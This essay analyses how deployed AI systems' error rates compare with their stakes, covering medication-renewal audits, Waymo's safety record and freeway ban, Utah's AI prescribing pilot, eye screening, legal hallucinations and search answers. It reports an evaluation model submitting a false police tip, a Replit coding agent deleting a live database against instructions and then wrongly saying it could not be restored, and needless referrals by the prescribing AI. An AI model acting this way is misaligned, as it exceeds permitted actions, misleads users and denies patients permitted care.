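Patients and pharmacists will report some wrong doses without an audit, but the team shouldn't treat the number of reports as the number of errors. A random audit lets the team estimate what share of wrong doses gets reported. Suppose the audits find 10 wrong doses, 4 of which patients had already reported. At that 40% rate, 40 reports in a year would suggest about 100 wrong doses, which would use up the whole budget.

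This estimate is rough. With 4 reports out of 10, the 95% range for the reporting rate is about 12% to 74%, so the 40 reports could reflect anywhere from 54 to 330 wrong doses. The team can narrow the range by auditing more decisions or by calling a random sample of patients.

The reporting rate will also differ by type of error. A patient is more likely to notice a tablet of the wrong colour than a dose that is out of date because a doctor lowered it last month. If the team applies one reporting rate to both, it will underestimate how often outdated doses occur, and those are probably the more dangerous error.

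### Noticing a rising error rate

Suppose an acceptable service normally gives 50 wrong doses a year, and people report 20 of them, or about 1.7 a month. The team could investigate whenever it receives five or more reports in a month. Chance alone would cause a false alarm about once every three years. If the error rate tripled, this rule would trigger an investigation after about two months on average, by which time about 22 patients would have received a wrong dose.

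Such a rule misses slower changes, because four reports every month would never trigger it. A *cumulative sum* can catch these changes by carrying evidence forward. Each month the team adds the number of reports to a running total, subtracts 3, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. The team investigates when the total reaches 4, so four consecutive months with four reports each would raise an alarm.

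When traffic is growing, the team has to measure error reports per request. Even then, reports can fall without errors becoming less frequent, because patients who come to trust the service may check its decisions less.

A program can monitor some warning signs before any error appears. Each day, it can count the patients with a recent change in treatment, whose requests the service gets wrong more often, without knowing whether any decision was right. It can also track how often the service refers requests and how often its supplier changes the model.

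### The cost of a late discovery

On 18 July 2026, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a form on a Philadelphia police website, suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had assigned the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to officers.

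In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic listed submitting sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended action, and judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. That seems fair for this tip, but only because it was labeled as spam. If the website had forwarded it, detectives could have spent weeks on it, or approached a grieving family, before learning it was false. The police also had no reason to suspect that an AI model had submitted the tip, so only Anthropic was likely to discover the mistake.

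A delay like this does much more harm when the error recurs. Suppose a faulty update makes the renewal service give a wrong dose in 1 request in 100, at an average of 199 units of harm each:

| Time until someone notices | Requests decided | Wrong doses | Units of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 548 | 5 | About 1,100 |
| 81 days | 44,000 | 440 | About 88,000 |

The second figure is nearly three times the team's harm budgets for a whole year, although the error itself is the same.

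### When a system can learn from its errors

A team can safely learn from a deployed system's errors only if it notices each kind of error before the harm becomes more than it can survive. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a precise version of this condition in *Low stakes alignment*, an essay on getting AI systems to act as people want. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

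His formal version uses three quantities. *ρ* is the most harm that one decision can do, *k* is the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on the results, and *T* is the total number of decisions. The goal is for the system's total shortfall, compared with one that behaves as intended, to stay within a constant multiple of

*ρ* × *k* × √*T*

Because √*T* grows more slowly than *T*, the average shortfall per decision shrinks as the system keeps learning. But this is reassuring only if *ρk*, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

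The renewal service at full traffic fails this condition. Even if developers could find and correct its errors every day, it would make 548 decisions between corrections, each of which could do 10,000 units of harm. The total could reach about 5.5 million units, while the yearly budgets add up to 30,000. If the team excludes every request that could put someone in hospital, so that the worst outcome is 100 units, and releases the service to only 12% of patients, the total falls to about 6,600. Both totals assume that every decision goes as badly as possible, but they show why the early stages are the best time to learn.

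Christiano used the condition to isolate one part of the alignment problem, choosing a good training objective. He didn't claim that real deployments meet the condition. His argument is also limited in practice because its mathematical guarantee holds for a simpler class of models than neural networks. For neural networks, he argues only that something similar is likely. The guarantee also requires knowing how good each decision was, which he concedes may depend on facts that emerge years later.

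Harm can build up even when every decision is low-stakes. *Low stakes alignment* describes a world that gets worse in a thousand tiny steps, none of which people understand. On a smaller scale, a service might renew a patient's sleeping pills every month, with each renewal looking reasonable, until the patient is dependent. Pharmacists who checked each renewal separately would approve them all, so they should also review some patients' whole histories.

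### What driverless cars have shown so far

Driverless taxis have the longest public record of any AI system whose errors can kill. Waymo, the American company with the largest such record, had driven 96 million miles without a human driver by June 2025 (EVMagz) and more than 220 million by March 2026 (Waymo, 2026). The total therefore took more than half a year to double, which left time to study the results.

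By the end of June 2026, it had reached 271.3 million miles. Waymo compared its crashes over that distance, whoever was at fault, with the number that human drivers would have had in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,023 | 182 | 82% |
| An airbag opened | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

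Chance can't explain the reduction in the first row. With 182 crashes, the 95% range extends about 15% either way, so the reduction is 79% even at the upper end. The human baseline is less certain, because Waymo raised it to account for a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo made no such correction for airbag crashes, where the reduction was also 82%.

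An independent study of an earlier period found a smaller but still large difference. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) applied one definition of a police-reportable crash to all the records. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's crash rate per mile was 68% lower than human drivers' overall but higher than theirs in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The study ended in 2024, and Waymo had driven only 3.2 million miles in Austin by June 2025, so a few crashes could have decided the Austin result. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles there, with 84% fewer injury crashes than the baseline.

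The record doesn't yet show whether the cars kill fewer people. Waymo says its cars have driven too few miles to test this, and it doesn't report deaths separately. Even with no deaths, its mileage would fall just short of the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation. The low number of serious crashes is encouraging, but it is only an indirect measure of deaths.

The 82% is also an average over many versions of the software, weighted towards recent ones because the fleet has grown. It can't show that next month's version is safe. Waymo approves each release through a separate review and treats the crash record as a check on that review.

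### The freeway pause

All these comparisons cover only ordinary streets, because Waymo had driven too few miles on freeways to include them. Freeways have a different mix of cases, so the street record doesn't carry over to them. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) shows how to adjust a reliability bound for such a change in conventional software by calculating how often each part of the code would run. This method doesn't help much with a neural network, which usually runs the same calculations for a clear street as for a closed freeway lane.

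In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway rides and issued a recall because its cars had trouble detecting construction zones. Its report to the federal government described more than a dozen cases in which cars had entered closed freeway work zones. The company resumed the rides later in the year, but Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes what happened next:

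- On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame.
- On 6 November, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.
- On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety".

Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, including those outside California, but kept operating on city streets. The company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said there were no injuries or collisions on Route 101.

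That no one was injured is a weak defence, because a car in a closed lane can kill road workers. Regulators were therefore right to count the incursions as warnings. The three cars on Route 101 also show how errors recur when a whole fleet runs the same software.

The department left Waymo's rides on city streets alone. Banning those would have sent passengers back to human drivers, who crash more often. That argument was weaker for freeways, where Waymo had no comparable record and its earlier repair had evidently not solved the problem. A stopping rule that covers one class of cases lets a company keep the benefits where the evidence is good.

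Before freeways reopen to Waymo's cars, the department wants proof that they can reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, but Potter reports no timetable. If the department chose to let cars drive into no more than 1 closure in 1,000, Waymo would need to handle about 3,000 different closures without a car driving into one. Ten cars passing the same closure would count as little more than one case. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, who can take over before a car reaches the workers.

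## How real deployments have matched stakes and errors

Few AI systems have a public record as long as Waymo's. Most deployers have had to decide with less evidence, and the five uses below show how differently they have gone about it:

| Use | Worst plausible failure | Evidence about errors | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription renewals in Utah | A patient bleeds or has a stroke | Doctors' opinions of the AI's decisions | Severity underestimated |
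| Screening for diabetic eye disease | A patient goes blind after a missed diagnosis | A trial with 900 patients | None serious |
| Legal research tools | A client loses a case over invented law | About 200 test questions | A check that existed only on paper |
| AI answers in web search | Someone follows dangerous medical advice | The company's count of policy violations | Exposure ignored |
| A coding agent | A company loses its data for good | No published rate | A check that existed only on paper |

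### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's pilot resembles the renewal example closely enough that the same arithmetic applies. A patient proves her identity, photographs her pill bottle or its label, and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. Doctronic's system also searches Surescripts, a US network for electronic prescriptions, and passes the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose.

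The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, provides for three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, doctors check every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors check every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors check 5–10% of renewals each month.

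This is a staged release, but each phase is much larger than the last, and the third has no size limit. If each patient counts as one decision, 250 decisions without a noticed error give an upper bound of about 1 in 83 on the rate of errors that the doctors would notice. By the highway handbook's cautious formula, there would then be an 80% chance of at least one error in the next 1,000 decisions. If the doctors noticed no errors in those either, the bound would fall to 1 in 417, which is still almost five times the renewal team's limit for wrong doses.

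IT Brief UK instead reports that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. If that means the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, they would check 2,250 prescriptions before the system acted alone. If they found no errors, that would support an upper bound on the error rate of 1 in 750 overall, but only 1 in 83 for each class. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in the second phase, not all of them. These versions would produce very different amounts of evidence, so the state should publish the one it is using.

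The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no threshold for ending a phase or stopping the pilot. Officials will have to decide what counts as good enough after seeing the results.

### One check for vitamins and blood thinners

The agreement's 192 permitted drugs include vitamin E, but also the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can cause dangerous rhythms in people with some kinds of heart disease. All 192 go through the same three phases. If 1 patient in 100 takes a blood thinner, as in the renewal example, the first 250 patients will include two or three.

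Doctronic's proposal described a routine refill as a "lower risk patient encounter" that could receive less regulatory scrutiny. Medical Economics reported in January that the pilot excluded higher-risk medicines and those needing regular laboratory monitoring. Yet the pilot's drug list includes levothyroxine and the heart-failure drug sacubitril-valsartan, and Nonalgorithmic points out that both need blood tests for safe use.

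Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer group, told the state that it could not safely treat renewals as low risk, because a patient's condition may have changed or laboratory work may be overdue. That is right for some of the drugs but overstated for others, such as vitamin E, which nobody needs a doctor's judgment to keep taking. The state could keep the fast route for harmless medicines and require a doctor's approval for the few that can put someone in hospital, with little loss of convenience.

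### What the doctors' agreement measures

In the pilot's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Fierce Healthcare reports that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the remaining 9%, they wanted more information, and a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

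The 97% figure is generous because second doctors reviewed only the renewals that the first doctors had objected to. If second doctors had also reviewed the approved renewals and queried 9% of them, both doctors would have approved only about 83 of every 100. The 91% figure is fairer to quote, though it still measures doctors' opinions rather than what happened to the patients.

A more serious problem with both figures is that the doctors judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new medicine, the doctor didn't see it either and would probably agree with the AI. The doubtful doctors asked for information such as confirmatory laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, noted that public documents don't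 show that the system can access laboratory results or doctors' notes, and that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

The state argues that human prescribers often lack this information too. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records, and compared the information available in the pilot with what prescribers across the country normally have when they renew a medicine. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, Utah officials added that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

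It is right to compare a service with the practice it replaces, but equal rates of agreement don't establish equal rates of harm. Doctors' disagreements with the AI may be more dangerous than their disagreements with each other. According to the slides, though, the disagreements generally involved mild risks, and the state had strengthened its requirements on health records, removed one drug from the list and started an independent evaluation.

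### The latest counts

Patients made 2,317 requests from January through September 2026, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. Nonalgorithmic cites these company figures from an October report by the radio station KUER and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both doctors disagreed with the AI on safety concerns.

Nonalgorithmic doesn't give the number of renewals that doctors reviewed, so the rate of safety concerns is uncertain. If doctors reviewed only the requests that the AI completed, they found a concern in at least 1 in 46. If they reviewed all 2,317 requests, the rate was 1 in 178. Not every safety concern is a wrong dose, and in the first phase a doctor could stop the renewal, but both rates are far above 1 in 2,000. If a service gave a wrong dose once in 46 requests, the patients in the renewal example would get more than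 4,000 wrong doses a year, compared with a limit of 100.

Doctronic says there have been no adverse events. Fewer than 600 renewals were completed, and even if all of them went well, that would not rule out an adverse event rate of 1 in 200. The result would also reflect the AI and the doctors together, because the doctors were still checking. At the pace of those nine months, the AI would need more than seven years to complete the 6,000 error-free cases that the renewal team requires for wrong doses alone.

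The pilot has handled too few renewals to have harmed many people. Its stakes are low for now because of this small scale and because a doctor reads each renewal. The argument is about what happens when the pilot expands and doctors no longer read every renewal.

### The dispute over suspending the pilot

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the service was live. In a letter dated 20 April (the Associated Press reported March), the board asked for an immediate suspension. Its members argued that each refill requires reassessment, and that patients who keep refilling without it may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

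The state refused the next day. Officials pointed out in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a licensed doctor was approving every renewal, that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. Patients and pharmacists could also ask for a human doctor.

This is a convincing answer to the request for suspension, because stopping a service in which a doctor approves every renewal would have prevented few errors and ended a useful source of data. But it doesn't answer the board's objection to the later phases. The American College of Physicians (ACP) took a better position, urging the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows that they are safe.

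By August the pilot was still in its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare, and the state and the board had set up a joint working group. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had said that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. An outside team that tested the system by attacking it had found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

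*Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports three new pilots in October that could eventually provide medicines and care plans without human review. The slides for the medical board mention about 40 more proposals. If each pilot has its own small error allowance, the state also needs to add up the allowances.

### Reviews that don't count

In November 2026 Utah's AI office published a draft law that would define what a proper check is. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that a licensed clinician would have to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it reached that patient, with the power to change or reject it. The draft lists five kinds of review that fall short:

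- reviewing some outputs and not others
- reviewing an output once the patient has already received it
- making sure that the software worked or the form has no blanks, and nothing more
- treating the clinician's silence as approval
- relying on a clinician who is overloaded, rushed or missing the facts needed to judge the case

The second and third phases of the Doctronic pilot depend on the first two items in this list. Under the draft, systems that act before or without a clinician's review could still operate through a special agreement with the state, as Doctronic's does, but the company couldn't describe the later checks as meaningful review.

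In medicine and elsewhere, checking a sample tells a team how often the system fails, but it doesn't protect anyone outside the sample. If doctors check 10% of prescription renewals after the medicine has gone out, they can shorten the harm from the errors they find but can't prevent it, so the catch rate before delivery is zero in the formula for errors that get through a check.

The last item is the hardest to enforce, because a clinician's signature looks the same whether or not they had enough time. A hospital could test whether clinicians have enough time by planting known errors. The draft would also require hospitals to record, for every AI tool, which version is running, which patients it is used on, who must review its output and who is told about failures.

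### The price of caution in Utah

Doctors judged 31% of the AI's referrals to be overly cautious. The AI referred 28% of all cases, so about 8.7% of patients were referred needlessly, which is above the renewal team's limit of 5%.

TechTarget quotes the state's AI office as writing, "For a new system like this, overcaution is appropriate and welcome." The office is right about a small pilot. If the same share held for all 2,317 requests, about 200 referrals were needless, which is 200 units of harm on the renewal example's scale. Preventing just two wrong doses would have justified the caution.

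At 200,000 requests a year, the same settings would cause 17,400 needless referrals. If 1 in 10,000 of these patients ran out of medicine and were hospitalized, the harm would double to about 35,000 units, more than the team's three budgets combined. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. The company should do this, but it would then have to restart the record of agreement.

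Delay also harms patients, and Doctronic considers that harm very large. Its other founder, Matt Pavelle, said that patients not taking their medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting the prescription. That would be 37,500 deaths a year, or roughly 375 in Utah, which has about 1% of the country's population. If automatic renewals could prevent one in ten of these, each month without a statewide service would mean about three preventable deaths.

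This estimate is probably much too high. Pavelle's 30% includes people who can't afford their medicine, whom a faster renewal doesn't help, and people who skip their pills may differ from others in ways that also affect their health. But no better figure exists for the pilot. The state has no robust evidence of benefit because it scheduled most of those measurements for the later phases. It should have asked patients from the first day whether they had missed any doses, which would have taken little effort. Without that information, nobody can say whether a slow rollout is prudent or leads to more deaths.

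The law can push people towards caution as well. Nonalgorithmic describes an experiment in which 652 adults judged a malpractice case against a radiologist who had missed a bleed in the brain:

| What the participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% |
| An AI had flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| An AI had flagged it, and half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% |

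A doctor who expects the second reaction has a reason to follow every flag, including the wrong ones. Hospitals that want independent judgment from their doctors should measure the false-alarm rate and keep a record that a jury can see.

### Eye screening with a pass mark

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, but early treatment prevents much of the damage. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the sale of IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina and decides, without a doctor, whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist.

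US rules sort medical devices into three classes by risk. Most class I devices, such as bandages, need no review before sale. Class II devices usually have to be shown to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, need full approval, which normally requires clinical trials. IDx-DR had no equivalent on the market, so it went through the "De Novo" route for new devices of low to moderate risk. The FDA put it in class II and attached special requirements, including clinical testing. As with the EU AI Act, the class determines how much evidence a maker must supply but doesn't set the error rate that patients should accept.

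The error rate came from a trial that Michael Abràmoff, the program's inventor, and his colleagues ran with 900 patients at ten primary care sites. They had set the pass marks in advance, at 85% for detecting disease and 82.5% for clearing patients without it. Among the 819 patients with usable results, the program did as follows:

| Patients | Number | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| With more than mild disease | 198 | 173 (87.4%) |
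| Without it | 621 | 556 (89.5%) |

Because the trial included only 198 diseased patients, the 95% range for the detection rate extends down to about 82%, and the true rate could be below the pass mark. Missing one case in eight also sounds alarming compared with a limit like 1 in 2,000.

Limits on the program's use reduce the harm from its misses. The disease usually progresses slowly, and a negative result comes with an instruction to return in 12 months. If misses were independent, the program would miss only about 1 diseased patient in 63 two years in a row, though it is more likely to miss an eye it has missed before. A year's delay could do the most harm to people who have symptoms such as blurred vision or have already been diagnosed with serious retinal disease, and the FDA excluded both groups.

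IDx-DR doesn't look for other diseases that an eye specialist would notice, such as glaucoma. It also refers about one healthy patient in ten, which takes up specialists' time. But many people with diabetes never reach a specialist. In a randomised trial of 164 people aged 8 to 21, published by Risa Wolf and colleagues in 2024, everyone offered the AI examination on the spot completed it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist went.

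That comparison allows a rough estimate of the harm from waiting for a more accurate program. If half of 1,000 adults with the disease kept an appointment with a specialist who never makes a mistake, the specialist would find 500 cases, while the program, at its trial rate, would find about 870. A regulator who waited would therefore leave about 370 more people undiagnosed for each year of delay. Adults in another clinic may behave differently, but the program would still find more cases unless more than 87% of them kept their appointments.

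### Legal research and invented cases

AI errors in legal filings are much easier to catch than a missed eye disease, yet they keep reaching the courts. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Anyone with access to a legal database could have found the error in minutes. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who keeps a public list of court decisions about AI-invented material, had recorded more than 500 by the end of 2025.

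The list can't provide an error rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. It also misses any invented case that neither the judge nor the other side looked up.

Companies that sell legal research tools connect a language model to a database of real cases, and some advertised that this eliminated invented citations. Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested this in 2024 with about 200 questions. Lexis+ AI gave a false answer, or cited a source that didn't support its claim, about 17% of the time. The rate was about 33% for Westlaw's tool and 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database.

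LexisNexis replied that its promise covered only the linked citations, which lead to real documents. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said its own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the questions customers actually ask. Both replies have some merit. The researchers had included questions with false premises and other traps, so their error rates don't reflect ordinary legal work. But a real case that doesn't support the argument is more dangerous than an invented one, because a quick search won't reveal the problem.

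The rules already required a check, since a lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for its contents. In the New York case, the lawyers did not do that check. Courts could enforce part of this duty by running every citation through ordinary software that confirms the case exists. A person would still have to read the case to find out whether it supports the claim.

### AI answers in web search

A wrong answer at the top of a search page is usually a minor failure, but it can reach a large number of people. Google's AI Overviews, which summarise web pages above the ordinary results, had two billion monthly users by July 2025. Soon after the feature launched in the US in May 2024, it displayed advice to put glue on pizza and eat rocks.

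Liz Reid, Google's head of search, answered that many of the strange results came from unusual questions that few serious pages covered, and that some circulating screenshots were fake. She wrote that Google had found content policy violations in fewer than 1 in 7 million unique queries. Google then restricted the feature for some kinds of questions and tightened its rules for health.

The rate is impressive but measures the wrong thing. It leaves out false answers that don't violate a content policy, and because it counts unique queries, it gives a question asked by a million people the same weight as a question asked by one. If each of the two billion users saw one answer a month and 1% were wrong, users would see 20 million wrong answers a month. If one answer in a million put somebody in hospital, 2,000 people a month would be hospitalized.

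Critics have measured higher error rates, also on a special set of cases. In 2025, journalists in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers to news questions from four AI assistants for a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers and a major inaccuracy in 20%. News changes quickly and the study covered assistants, not search summaries, so neither figure applies to Google's AI Overviews as a whole. To set a sensible limit on errors, Google would need the rate of harmful errors in a random sample of the answers people see, weighted by how often they see them, with health questions counted separately.

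### The deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI coding agent from Replit. He had told it to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and restored it.

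The error was ordinary, since programmers also sometimes run the wrong command. It was serious because the agent had access to the live data and the only safeguard was a written instruction. Nobody has published how often such agents ignore an instruction, but even a low rate would cause frequent incidents across many customers. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and one in 100,000 is destructive, it will destroy something about every 100 days. If 10,000 customers each run one such agent, there will be about 100 incidents a day.

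In defense of such tools, Lemkin got his data back, and the agent had built in days what might have taken a team weeks. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. The separation is the better safeguard because it doesn't depend on the user choosing the right mode. An agent confined to a copy of the data can still run the same wrong command, but the customer loses an afternoon's work instead of the live data.
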